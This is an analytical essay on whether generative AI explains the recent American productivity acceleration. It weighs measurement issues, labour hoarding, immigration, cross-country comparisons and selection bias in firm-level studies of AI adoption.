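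Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, instead value free content at what it costs to provide, which is closer to how national accountants treat other goods without a market price. The paper treats free content as barter, in which people receive it in exchange for looking at advertisements, receiving marketing or giving up personal data. Free versions of AI tools count as marketing for the paid ones. Only household use adds to GDP, because free content that a business uses is an input to something else.

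The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* estimates that including free content would have raised annual GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022 and 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. Productivity growth would have been 0.08 points higher from 1995 to 2022 and 0.18 points higher from 2022 to 2025. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is probably why the effect grew after 2022.

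The recent figure depends heavily on an assumption about prices. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI content fell by 41 percent a year. Half of their index comes from the price of cloud computing, which had been fairly stable. The other half comes from the size of AI training datasets, which doubles every eight months. That amounts to 2.8-fold growth in a year, which the index counts as a 65 percent fall in the price of AI software. But a chatbot trained on twice as much data is not necessarily twice as useful. If the true price fell more slowly, free AI added less to growth than estimated. Nakamura and colleagues call their estimates preliminary.

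### Prices that miss changes in quality

Statistics can also miss improvements in paid AI services. Statisticians calculate real growth by adjusting spending for price changes, using a price index called a deflator. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model becomes twice as useful, the deflator should fall by half. If the deflator stays flat, real output doesn't include the improvement.

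The prices that AI companies publish are a poor guide to the cost of a task. The companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. Soto and colleagues note that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task. Suppose an old model costs $2 per million tokens and uses two million on a task, while a new one costs $5 per million and uses half a million. The price per token has risen by 150 percent, but the cost of the task has fallen from $4 to $2.50.

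Adjusting fully for quality can produce enormous growth rates. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. If an industry that made up 0.1 percent of GDP grew this fast, it would add 0.001 × 2,500 = 2.5 percentage points to GDP growth, about as much as the whole American economy grows in a good year. Korinek and McKelvey offer their measure as a complement to the national accounts. It indicates how quickly AI is improving, but if it were added to ordinary GDP growth, the result would depend largely on one deflator.

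#### Servers

Errors in deflators can also shift measured growth between capital deepening and TFP. Suppose American firms import better servers and statisticians miss the improvement. The statisticians will understate real investment and real imports by the same amount, so GDP is still right. But they will also understate the growth of the capital stock, so the extra output from the better servers appears as TFP growth. An economist could mistake this for evidence that firms had learned to use AI well.

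#### Services

Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians infer output from revenue in many services. Suppose AI lets a translation agency handle twice as many documents with the same staff, and competition halves its prices. Revenue stays the same while output doubles. If the deflator reflects the price cut, measured labour productivity doubles too. If it doesn't, AI appears to have had no effect on the agency.

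### AI as an intermediate input

When one business buys AI from another, much of the benefit may appear in the statistics for the buyer's industry. Suppose a bank pays an AI company $1 million a year and, with the same staff, provides $3 million more in services to households. The AI company's value added rises by $1 million, assuming it buys nothing from other firms. The bank's value added rises by $2 million, because statisticians subtract what it paid for the AI. GDP rises by $3 million, but someone who looked only at the AI industry would miss two-thirds of the gain.

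If a bank pays an AI company $1 million and the bank's own services do not improve, the AI company's value added rises by $1 million, the bank's falls by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change. The revenue of AI companies therefore does not measure how much their business customers have gained.

National accountants also have to decide whether a purchase is an input or an investment. If they recorded the bank's $1 million as investment in software, GDP would rise by $1 million even if the AI turned out to be useless.

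### When a measurement error can explain an acceleration

As Triplett argued about the slowdown of the 1970s, a measurement error changes the *acceleration* of productivity only if the error itself has changed:

change in measured growth = change in true growth + change in the error

Leaving a large amount of investment out of the statistics does not necessarily distort measured growth. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that research and development went with a lot of unrecorded capital, yet correcting for this barely changed TFP growth, because companies had invested at a steady pace for decades. When they extended the correction to the unrecorded capital that went with software and hardware, the slowdown in TFP growth after 2004 became larger, because the correction raised growth more in the boom years before the slowdown than during it. They later revised these early estimates.

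If the price assumptions are right, the statistics missed 0.08 percentage points of annual productivity growth from free content before 2022 and 0.18 points afterwards. Productivity would then have accelerated by 0.1 points more than the official figures show, so this error cannot help explain the 0.7-point acceleration they do show.

The J-curve could explain that acceleration, but only with a large swing in unrecorded investment. American nonfarm business produces roughly $23 trillion a year, so 0.7 percent of its output is about $160 billion. If true TFP growth and recorded capital deepening did not change, the annual increase in unrecorded investment would have had to shrink by that amount, the annual increase in income from unrecorded capital would have had to grow by it, or the two changes together would have had to add up to it. Soto and colleagues note that the data often don't fully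 capture such investment, which makes it hard to check whether a swing of this size occurred.

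## Other causes that moved at the same time

Even if the whole 0.7-point acceleration in American productivity is real, AI is only one of several possible causes. The economy was still recovering from the pandemic when generative AI appeared. Employers were adjusting their workforces, people were starting businesses and changing jobs more often, immigration rose and then fell, and many office workers had stopped commuting.

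### From the pandemic to widespread use of AI

In *Productivity up 2.3 percent in 2024* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in 2020 at 5.4 percent. Output fell by 2.7 percent that year, but hours worked fell by 7.7 percent. Many of the lost hours were in restaurants, hotels and shops, where workers produce less per hour than average, so the average rose without anyone becoming more efficient. The average fell again as these workers returned. Syverson considers the swing mostly a false signal from such changes in the workforce and in how intensively firms used staff and equipment. The faster trend began around the middle of 2022, after the swing ended.

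The table shows annual productivity growth alongside the spread of generative AI. The growth rates for 2023 and 2024 come from *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database. The figures on AI use come from a tracker by Alex Bick and colleagues, which The Economist cites.

| Period | Productivity growth | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.4% | Not yet in wide use |
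| 2021 | 2.0% | Not yet in wide use |
| 2022 | −1.5%, with faster growth from mid-year | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 2.1% | Early adoption |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 31% of workers use it by November, in about 4% of all work hours |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 41% of workers use it by November; 5.7% of work hours by mid-year |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Adoption still rising, but most firms use it lightly or not at all |

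If the acceleration began some five months before ChatGPT came out, ChatGPT did not start it, but the start date is uncertain. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) used a statistical model that dates the first signs of a change in trend to early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The slow spread of AI is stronger evidence than the release date that ChatGPT did not start the acceleration. Hardly any firm could have reorganised around ChatGPT within a few months, and even two years later people were using generative AI in only about one work hour in 25.

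AI could still be contributing to growth now, because one cause can start an acceleration and another can sustain it. Suppose the recovery from the pandemic added 0.7 points to growth in 2023 and only 0.2 points in 2026, while AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.5 points. Productivity would grow by 2.2 percent throughout, and the change would not show in the national figures. If the earlier causes had kept their full strength, a large contribution from AI should have pushed growth above 2.2 percent. That hasn't happened, so AI's contribution can be large only if the other causes have faded.

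The information sector, which includes software publishers, offers some evidence that AI has contributed to productivity growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than before, and much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. But Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, show that the sector's total factor productivity growth was already rising, from −0.1 percent a year in 1987–1995 to 0.9 percent in 1995–2004 and 1.5 percent in 2004–2023. Some of the recent growth could be a continuation of that trend.

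### The release of hoarded workers

Employers who expect a fall in demand to be brief often keep workers they don't currently need, because hiring and training replacements later would cost more. Economists call this labour hoarding. Output per hour falls while it lasts and recovers when it ends. Suppose a firm employs 104 people to do the work of 100. If it lets the extra four go over four years, its output per worker grows by about 1 percent a year without any new technology, and that growth stops once they are gone.

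The official figures for 2022 look consistent with overstaffing. Hours worked grew by 4.1 percent that year and output by 2.5 percent. CSIS argues that firms have been correcting this since, and that the correction explains the acceleration better than AI does.

CSIS starts from the national totals. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed. CSIS calculates that this slowdown is large enough to account for the entire pickup in TFP growth. The calculation does not identify a cause, because when output growth is steady, any acceleration in productivity has to appear as slower growth in hours, whether firms are releasing hoarded workers or replacing them with AI.

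CSIS concludes from earlier periods that recent growth looks like 2009, not the 1990s. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, up from a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped mainly because firms cut labour faster than output. Hours were rising even in 1987–1995, before the computer boom. The comparison is suggestive, but the supply of workers also differed. By 2025 tighter immigration policy was holding back the labour force, so a technology boom could have come with slow growth in hours and only moderate growth in output.

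Comparing industries is more informative, because if AI caused the acceleration, the industries most exposed to it should have changed most. CSIS tested six measures of AI exposure, one of which draws on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of them predicted which industries had the largest slowdown in hours growth after 2022, or which had accelerating productivity through 2024.

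Labour hoarding did predict the slowdown in hours, and the relationship was statistically significant. Industries that had kept more workers than they needed through 2021 later reduced the growth of hours the most. When CSIS put hoarding into the same regression as each of the AI measures, hoarding remained a strong predictor and no AI measure became one.

Other research supports the conclusion that AI did not cause the slowdown in hours. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on the labour market so far to be small and mixed, and Syverson finds remarkably little effect on employment in the early studies.

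But the result for AI is limited because the industry data end in 2024, before much of the growth in AI use. CSIS says the test can rule out only effects large enough to move whole industries by then. Exposure is also an imprecise measure of how much an industry uses AI, and imprecise measures tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is. If CSIS measured hoarding more accurately than AI exposure, the joint test would have favored hoarding.

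The result for hoarding is narrower than the conclusion CSIS draws from it. Hoarding predicted which industries slowed the growth of hours, but that doesn't show it predicted where productivity accelerated. An industry that cuts hours because its sales are falling may be no more productive afterwards. Data errors could also create part of the link between hoarding and slower growth in hours. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021 and corrected the error later, the industry could appear to have hoarded workers and then released them.

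Hoarding also doesn't easily explain why productivity grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026 than it had from 2007 to 2019. When firms take on too many workers and later let them go, productivity falls and then recovers, and the two should roughly cancel out. Releasing workers hoarded during the pandemic can explain the strong growth after 2022, but it can explain the faster growth over the full period only if firms were already overstaffed in 2019 or are unusually short of workers now.

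Labor hoarding is also a weaker explanation in the information and communication technology sector. According to Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, firms there kept cutting jobs even as the industry boomed (Fortune, 2026).

### Other explanations for the acceleration

#### New businesses and job switching

Productivity can rise when workers move to more productive firms, even if no firm improves. Suppose average output is $60 an hour, and each year 1 percent of all hours move from firms that produce $50 an hour to firms that produce $80. Average output rises by 30 cents, or 0.5 percent, a year.

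Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic eased. Syverson notes that the timing matches the start of the acceleration, which gives this explanation an advantage over AI. The Cleveland Fed adds that the increases reversed a long decline in both, which some economists blame for part of the productivity slowdown after 2005. FXStreet (2025), in a market analysis, also thinks this probably helped.

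This explanation fits 2022 and 2023 better than later years. Employers added hardly any jobs in 2025, which left workers with fewer chances to move. New businesses may still be contributing, since it can take years for the good ones to grow and the bad ones to close. In January 2025, the Cleveland Fed said it was too early to know whether the rise in business formation would last.

#### Immigration and the mix of workers

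The Economist suggests that tighter immigration policy has raised average productivity by removing workers from sectors with low output per worker, such as construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect.

The effect depends on how many people leave and how much they produced per hour. If workers who account for 1 percent of hours leave, and they produced half as much per hour as the average, output falls by 0.5 percent and output per hour rises by about 0.5 percent. For departures to explain the whole 0.7-point acceleration, workers this productive who account for 1.4 percent of hours would have to leave every year, which is equivalent to more than two million payroll jobs.

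A changing mix of workers could have added a few tenths of a point to productivity growth in 2025, but it can't have started the faster trend. Growth had already picked up in 2023 and 2024, when immigration was adding to the labour force. The Cleveland Fed points out that this would normally slow productivity growth, so immigration makes the acceleration in those years harder to explain.

In the official accounts, labour quality contributed only 0.1 points more to productivity growth in 2025 than on average in 2007–2019. However, the bureau's labour quality index would not capture a shift away from construction among workers of the same age, education and sex.

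#### Labour-saving investment

When workers become scarce and expensive, machines that were previously not worth buying become profitable. For example, a machine that costs $36,000 a year becomes worth buying if the annual cost of the worker it replaces rises from $34,000 to $38,000. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) argues that rapidly rising costs led firms to invest heavily in many kinds of automation, and that this investment is probably a major source of the faster growth since the pandemic. He considers AI a plausible contributor but unlikely to be the only one.

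Most of the gain from such investment should appear as capital deepening, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the official accounts, capital deepening, including from spending on AI, could explain about 0.2 points of the acceleration. FXStreet found in August 2025 that capital's contribution had hardly changed since the pandemic, which left TFP as the source of the faster growth. Automation could also raise TFP if firms get more from the machines than they cost, but so could many other changes.

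The effects of labour shortages are also difficult to separate from those of AI. A warehouse that can't find enough workers might buy conveyor belts and AI forecasting software in the same year. The shortage is then a confounder, and someone who compared this warehouse with one that had plenty of workers would attribute the effects of the conveyor belts to AI.

#### Remote work and supply chains

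Remote work can raise measured productivity if people have fewer interruptions, if firms can recruit from further away, or if employees spend some of their former commuting time on extra, unrecorded work. It can also lower productivity by making it harder to train new staff or coordinate a team. According to FXStreet, the overall effect is unsettled.

The productivity gain from working from home should raise growth only temporarily, whatever its size. If working from home makes an economy 2 percent more productive and firms take four years to adapt, annual growth is half a percentage point higher for four years and then returns to its old rate. The Cleveland Fed makes this point about both working from home and supply chains. Factories that had stood idle for lack of parts could produce more with the same staff once deliveries resumed. That probably helped growth in 2023, but it is unlikely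 to explain growth in 2026.

### How long it takes to detect a new trend

Economists are trying to explain an acceleration in productivity without yet knowing whether the trend has changed. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, notes that productivity growth over a year has ranged from −2 to 7 percent, around a long-run average of just over 2 percent. Williams, president of the New York Fed, says that distinguishing a new trend from ordinary fluctuations often takes years. After productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, the White House Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend gradually and did not cut it sharply until 1979.

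A rough calculation shows how many years it should take to distinguish growth of 2.2 percent from growth of 1.5 percent. The standard deviation measures how far growth in a typical year lies from the average. Averaging over more years reduces the effect of these fluctuations:

standard error of the average = standard deviation ÷ √(number of years)

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Rearranging gives

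years needed = (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ size of the change)²

The annual growth rates in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points for 2005–2019 and about 1.5 points for 1992–2025, which includes the dotcom boom and the pandemic. For a change of 0.7 points, the 2005–2019 figure gives (1.96 × 1.1 ÷ 0.7)² = 9.5 years.

| Change in annual growth | Years needed if growth varies as in 2005–2019 | Years needed if it varies as in 1992–2025 |
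|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points (from 1.3% to 3.0%) | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 points (from 1.5% to 2.2%) | 10 | 18 |
| 0.25 points | 75 | 140 |

With the smaller standard deviation, an average of 2.2 percent over four years is compatible with a trend anywhere between 1.1 and 3.3 percent, which includes the old trend of 1.5 percent. A contribution of a quarter of a percentage point, about what computers added in the early 1990s, could go undetected in the national data for a lifetime.

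These figures are too optimistic in one respect: after ten years, a true change of 0.7 points would have only about an even chance of showing up as significant, because random variation could pull the measured average below the threshold. An 80 percent chance would require roughly twice as long. The formula also treats the old trend of 1.5 percent as known exactly, although economists had to estimate it from equally variable data. But it also assumes that each year is independent of the last. If weak years tend to follow strong ones, as happened after 2020, the fluctuations partly cancel out and a new trend becomes visible sooner.

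Economists can also use more than annual averages. The Cleveland Fed's model uses quarterly data on productivity, wages and consumption, and assumes that the economy switches between a slow and a fast trend, estimated at 1.3 and 3.0 percent a year. With the data available at the time, it would have detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. That is close to the two or three years in the table for a change of 1.7 points, so this result does not show that a change of 0.7 points would be as easy to detect. The model has also given several false alarms, mostly around recessions.

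Recent estimates of the probability that America is in a period of high productivity growth range from 21 to 57 percent. The Cleveland Fed put it at 41 percent in January 2025, after a data revision raised average productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points. Before the revision, its model had indicated that growth was still on the slow trend. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated 57 percent for the end of 2025 using labour productivity, but 21 percent using utilisation-adjusted TFP. Musalem cites 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026.

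Part of the difficulty may be that growth fits neither of the Cleveland Fed's two trends. A trend of 2.2 percent is almost exactly halfway between them, so the model's results could remain inconclusive for a long time even if growth had settled there. The San Francisco Fed found that its own model would not have clearly identified the computer boom from data up to 1997 either. It takes this as a reason for cautious optimism, but the model's results would be just as uncertain if no boom were coming. Even clear evidence that the trend had changed would not show that AI had changed it.

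### The same tools in other countries

ChatGPT and its competitors became available in most rich countries at about the same time. If access to them were enough to speed up national productivity growth within a few years, productivity growth should have risen across those countries.

Productivity growth doesn't seem to have picked up in most advanced economies outside the United States. In early 2026 Capital Economics expected it to remain slow in the euro zone, and in August the firm saw little sign of AI supporting activity or productivity in Canada, although investment in information technology there was accelerating. Baily and colleagues found in late 2025 that American productivity growth matched or exceeded that of most other advanced economies. Britain is an exception, with faster growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence because it covers only one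 year and was affected by a new way of counting hours.

This pattern counts against the idea that AI tools raise productivity wherever people can use them, but it is less useful for measuring AI's effect in America. Suppose productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points in America after 2022 and by 0.1 points in a comparison country. A difference-in-differences estimate would be 0.6 points, but that would include the effects of everything else that changed differently in the two places. For example, Europe had a much worse energy crisis in 2022, and many European governments had paid firms to keep workers on during the pandemic, whereas many American employers laid workers off.

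Countries also differ in ways that affect how much they gain from the same technology. Baily and colleagues emphasise that America spends heavily on research, that its large technology companies carry out two thirds of the world's corporate research in information technology, and that its workers and capital move easily to better firms. Comparing America with other countries would not remove the effect of these advantages if they helped it recover faster from the pandemic or make better use of AI.

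Comparing a country with slower-growing ones can overstate the effect of adopting a technology. Europeans could buy the same computers as Americans in 1995–2004, but Baily and colleagues note that only the United States among the slowing leading economies had a surge in productivity, mainly because of its role in the global technology industry. Someone who used Europe as the counterfactual would have credited computer use with the whole difference, including the part that came from making computers.

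## Which firms, workers and countries adopt AI

Comparing firms within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing America with Europe, but it introduces selection bias, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and adopters differ from other firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that younger and more productive firms used AI more. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, found that adoption in Italy was higher among larger firms, knowledge-intensive firms and firms with higher labour costs.

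### Splitting the gap between adopters and other firms

When firms that use AI are more productive than firms that don't, the difference has two parts:

observed gap = effect of AI on adopters + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose firms that adopt AI produce $69 per hour of work and other firms produce $60, but the adopters would have produced $67 without AI because they have better managers and newer equipment. AI then accounts for $2 of the $9 gap, and management and equipment account for the other $7. Attributing the whole gap to AI would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

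The error carries over into national figures. If adopters account for a fifth of all hours worked, AI has raised average output by 0.2 × 2 = $0.40 an hour, or about 0.7 percent. Crediting AI with the whole gap would put the increase at $1.80 an hour, or 3 percent.

Comparing changes over time removes any part of the head start that stays constant. Suppose that three years earlier, before anyone used AI, the future adopters produced $63 an hour and the others $58. The gap has grown from $5 to $9, so the difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is $4. This is closer to the true effect of $2 but still twice as large, because the better firms' productivity was already growing faster and would have widened the gap by $2 without AI.

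Selection can also hide a benefit. If struggling firms turn to AI, they may produce $58 an hour with it and $55 without it. That is still less than the $60 other firms produce, so AI appears to do harm.

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) applied two methods to 809 American financial institutions and got opposite results. In one model, using generative AI was associated with higher returns. The other method compared how adopting and non-adopting banks changed after the release of ChatGPT, giving more weight to non-adopters whose earlier performance resembled that of the adopters. It estimated that adoption reduced return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi concludes that strong banks adopt AI and then bear the cost of installing it.

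The explanation is plausible, but the fall is implausibly large. American banks typically earn a return on equity of a little over 10 percent, so adoption would have cut their profits by more than a third. Interest rates rose steeply around the same time, and several regional banks failed in early 2023. If banks that mentioned AI in their filings held different loans and bonds from the rest, these events could explain much of the difference.

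### Computers, pencils and wages

Labour economists met the same problem with computers. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger of Princeton analysed American household surveys from 1984 and 1989 that asked people whether they used a computer at work. He found that users earned 10 to 15 percent more than non-users with similar education, experience and other characteristics. If computers caused this premium, their spread could explain a third to a half of the rise in the financial return to education during the 1980s.

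John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested this reasoning in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), using German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. In the 1991–92 survey, computer users earned roughly 17 percent more than otherwise similar workers. But workers who used a pen or pencil earned roughly 13 percent more, and those who used a telephone or worked sitting down had similar premiums.

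Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. Pencil users must have earned more because of the jobs they held or because of abilities that the surveys did not record. The same could be true of computer users. Krueger had checked for this kind of bias and found that people who used a computer only at home earned a much smaller premium than those who used one at work. But this doesn't rule out that employers gave computers to the workers they already valued most.

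The pencil study shows that Krueger's method produces a large wage premium even for a tool that could not have caused one, but it does not prove that computers left wages unchanged.

A wage premium for AI users would be just as hard to interpret. aleximas notes that people in middle- and upper-wage office jobs do much of the work that involves AI, and that one survey found managers using it at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. But in most experiments, less experienced workers gain the most. A simple comparison would therefore show AI users earning more, even if AI helped the lowest-paid users most.

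Researchers could repeat the pencil test on firms by also asking whether they use a tool that should hardly affect productivity, such as electronic signatures. If users of that tool had as large a productivity lead over other firms as AI users do, the AI users' lead would be weak evidence that AI raises productivity.

### An instrument built from American firms

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank (2026) try to remove selection from European firm-level data. They estimate that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs in the short run.

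The data come from an annual survey of about 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, which the researchers linked to company accounts. They match each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that resemble it in innovation, investment, management practices and use of outside finance. The share of those American firms that use AI is the instrument for the European firm's adoption. The estimate also controls for country, sector, year and several financial variables.

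Suppose there are two groups of European firms, and 50 percent of the American firms that resemble the first group use AI, compared with 30 percent of those that resemble the second. If adoption in Europe follows the same pattern, it is 20 percentage points higher in the first group. If that group is also 0.8 percent more productive, the estimated effect of adoption on productivity is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 percent.

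American adoption can be used to estimate AI's effect on European firms' productivity only if it is related to a firm's productivity solely through that firm's own use of AI. A reader comment under Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reproduces the researchers' argument that this condition holds. American firms operate under different laws, institutions and policies, so their decisions should reflect what the technology can do and not conditions in Europe. For example, a German subsidy might raise both AI use and productivity in Germany, but it would not affect American adoption.

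The instrument deals well with that sort of local confounder but less well with the characteristics of the firms themselves. A European firm gets a high value on the instrument because it resembles American firms that adopt AI, and it resembles them because it innovates, invests heavily and has good managers. All of these could raise productivity without AI. In the example, if better management alone made the first group 0.8 percent more productive, the estimated effect of AI would be 4 percent even though AI had no effect.

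Controlling for management, innovation and investment would reduce this bias, but the same characteristics determine which American firms each European firm is matched with. The more completely the researchers control for them, the less variation remains in the instrument. The researchers show that the matched American and European firms look alike, but this does not solve the problem, because the bias comes from differences between European firms.

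The assumption could fail in other ways:

- A worldwide boom in demand for one industry's products could lead its firms on both sides of the Atlantic to adopt AI and also raise their output per worker. Separate controls for sector and year don't remove a shock that hits one sector in one year.
- American firms that adopt AI may cut prices or improve their products, which would directly affect European competitors.
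- The 800 American firms are few for such detailed matching. If they were spread evenly over ten sectors and four sizes, each group would have 20 firms, and an adoption rate of 35 percent would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Errors of this kind make the estimate less precise.

Aldasoro and colleagues found no fall in employment at firms that adopted AI, but those firms could be taking business from competitors that then cut staff. The researchers attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening because employment did not fall. Higher productivity without a fall in employment does imply that output rose, but only data on capital can show whether firms used more capital or used the same capital more efficiently.

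*AI adoption, productivity and employment* also reports higher wages at adopting firms. Ropele and Tagliabracci's Italian evidence suggests that higher wages could be a cause of adoption rather than a result, since high labour costs give a firm more reason to automate.

Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and firms gained more if they spent more on software, data and training. Accounts differ on how much training mattered. Slashdot's summary says an extra percentage point of spending on training increased the effect of AI by 5.9 percent, which would turn a 4 percent gain into 4.2 percent. aleximas reports an increase of 5.9 percentage points, which would turn it into 9.9 percent. Firms that spend more on training probably also differ in other ways.

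Even if the 4 percent figure is right, it is a one-off gain, like the gain from remote work, not extra growth every year.

### Companies in the S&P 500

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful productivity gain among large American companies. The study used the 2016 to 2025 annual reports of 510 companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index. A language model scored each company on the paragraphs that contained an AI-related term, from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2022, 5 percent of companies scored 4 or 5. By 2025, 10 percent scored 4 and 11 percent scored 5.

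Annual reports have one advantage over surveys, because American law forbids companies to make materially false statements in them. Industries with high average scores also tended to have high adoption in a Census Bureau survey. But the scores partly measure how companies choose to describe themselves, so individual scores can be odd. Apple scored 1 every year. Amazon also scored 1 until 2018, although it had long used machine learning to recommend products. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 but 1 from 2020 to 2024.

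The study measures productivity as revenue per employee and compares each company with itself over time, after removing changes common to all companies in a year. Outside the technology sector, companies had about 4 percent lower revenue per employee when they were exploring or piloting AI than when they scored 1. For companies with deep integration, the difference was −0.1 percent, with a standard error of 3.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −7.5 to +7.3 percent, so the result is compatible with the 4 percent gain in Europe, no gain, or a loss.

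One reason for the wide interval is that only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the top score. A group this small can easily produce misleading results. For example, deep integration was associated with profit margins 12.6 percentage points higher, in a sample where the average margin was 12 percent, and with a market value about 23 percent lower relative to assets. Yu and colleagues traced much of the lower valuation to two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices had fallen because of weak demand and slower growth while they were adopting AI. Without them, the difference shrank to 13 percent.

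Yu and colleagues say that none of their results are causal. Comparing a company with itself over time controls for lasting advantages such as a strong brand, but not for a new chief executive who introduces AI and closes unprofitable divisions in the same year. Yu and colleagues also suggest that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive workers may find AI more attractive, which would hide a benefit. Companies that scored 5 throughout, such as Alphabet, provide little evidence about the effect of adoption because their scores never changed.

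### Exposure from before ChatGPT

Another approach avoids comparing firms by whether they chose to adopt AI. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes comparing firms by the jobs their workers did before ChatGPT existed. Each occupation has an exposure score for how much of its work a language model could do. A firm's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how much it paid each occupation in 2019–2021:

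firm exposure = sum of (occupation's share of payroll × occupation's exposure score)

If 30 percent of a firm's payroll goes to occupations with a score of 0.8 and the rest to occupations with a score of 0.2, its exposure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Researchers would then test whether productivity rose more from 2019–2022 to 2023–2025 in more exposed firms than in less exposed firms in the same industry. Managers could not have chosen their 2019 staff in response to a product released in November 2022.

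Agyekum uses exposure to estimate the effect of adoption, dividing the difference in productivity growth by the difference in adoption, as in the European example.

This design assumes that without AI, more and less exposed firms in the same industry would have had the same productivity growth. The pandemic makes that doubtful. Exposed firms employ many office workers, who could work from home in 2020 and 2021, while firms with more shop or warehouse staff suffered more disruption. Faster productivity growth at the less exposed firms as they recovered would make AI look less useful than it was. A lasting increase in demand for digital services would make it look more useful. And because almost every firm has some exposure, the design can't measure the total effect of AI.

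Agyekum has so far tested the method only on 20,000 simulated firms with a known AI effect, which it estimated well. Researchers commonly check whether exposed and unexposed firms were already on different paths before the technology arrived. In the simulation, with only about 40 industries, one standard version of this check often found different paths when there were none. Agyekum plans to apply the method to Canadian business records. Until then, the method provides no evidence about how much AI has helped real firms.

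### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies of real firms, including McElheran and colleagues' work on American factories.

| Study | Firms | What counts as adoption | How it deals with selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | About 12,000 European firms, 2019–2024 | Using big data analytics and AI | Adoption by similar American firms | 4% higher labour productivity |
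| Yu and colleagues | 510 large American companies, 2016–2025 | Score based on annual reports | Same company over time | No clear change in revenue per employee |
| McElheran and colleagues | American factories, surveyed for 2021 | Industrial uses such as machine vision | Controls, changes over time and an instrument | Lower total factor productivity |
| Kikuchi | 809 American financial institutions, 2018–2025 | Mentioning generative AI in filings | Non-adopters with a similar past | 4.28 points lower return on equity |

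These studies measure different technologies and outcomes. The European survey covers big data analytics as well as AI, and most of its data predate widespread use of chatbots, so the 4 percent gain is not an estimate for generative AI. If a factory buys robots along with AI, output per worker can rise while total factor productivity falls, so the European and American factory results could both be right. Revenue per employee can rise simply because a company hires contractors instead of staff.

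The definition of adoption also affects the size of the estimate. Suppose AI makes firms 8 percent more productive if they have rebuilt their work around it, and does nothing for firms that only have a few chatbot subscriptions. If one adopter in five has rebuilt its work, the average effect on adopters is 1.6 percent. Studying only firms that use AI intensively avoids this dilution but makes selection bias worse, because rebuilding a business takes money and good management. Misclassifying firms can also dilute an estimate, which could partly explain why the S&P 500 study found so little.

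Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. An executive could easily overlook a 1 percent gain, but a typical gain of 4 percent would be harder to miss. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

### How many firms use AI

Survey estimates of AI adoption differ by much more than sampling error can explain. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports that a European Central Bank survey found 52 percent of eurozone workers using AI in 2026, up from 26 percent in 2024. Adoption rates for firms range from about 10 to 69 percent.

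| Source of the figure | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in Yu and colleagues | American firms, October 2025 | Producing goods and services | 10% |
| US Census Bureau, in Yu and colleagues | American firms, April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Statistics Canada, in Agyekum | Canadian firms, second quarter of 2026 | Producing goods or delivering services | 19.2% |
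| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italian firms, 2024 | Current use of AI | About 10% |
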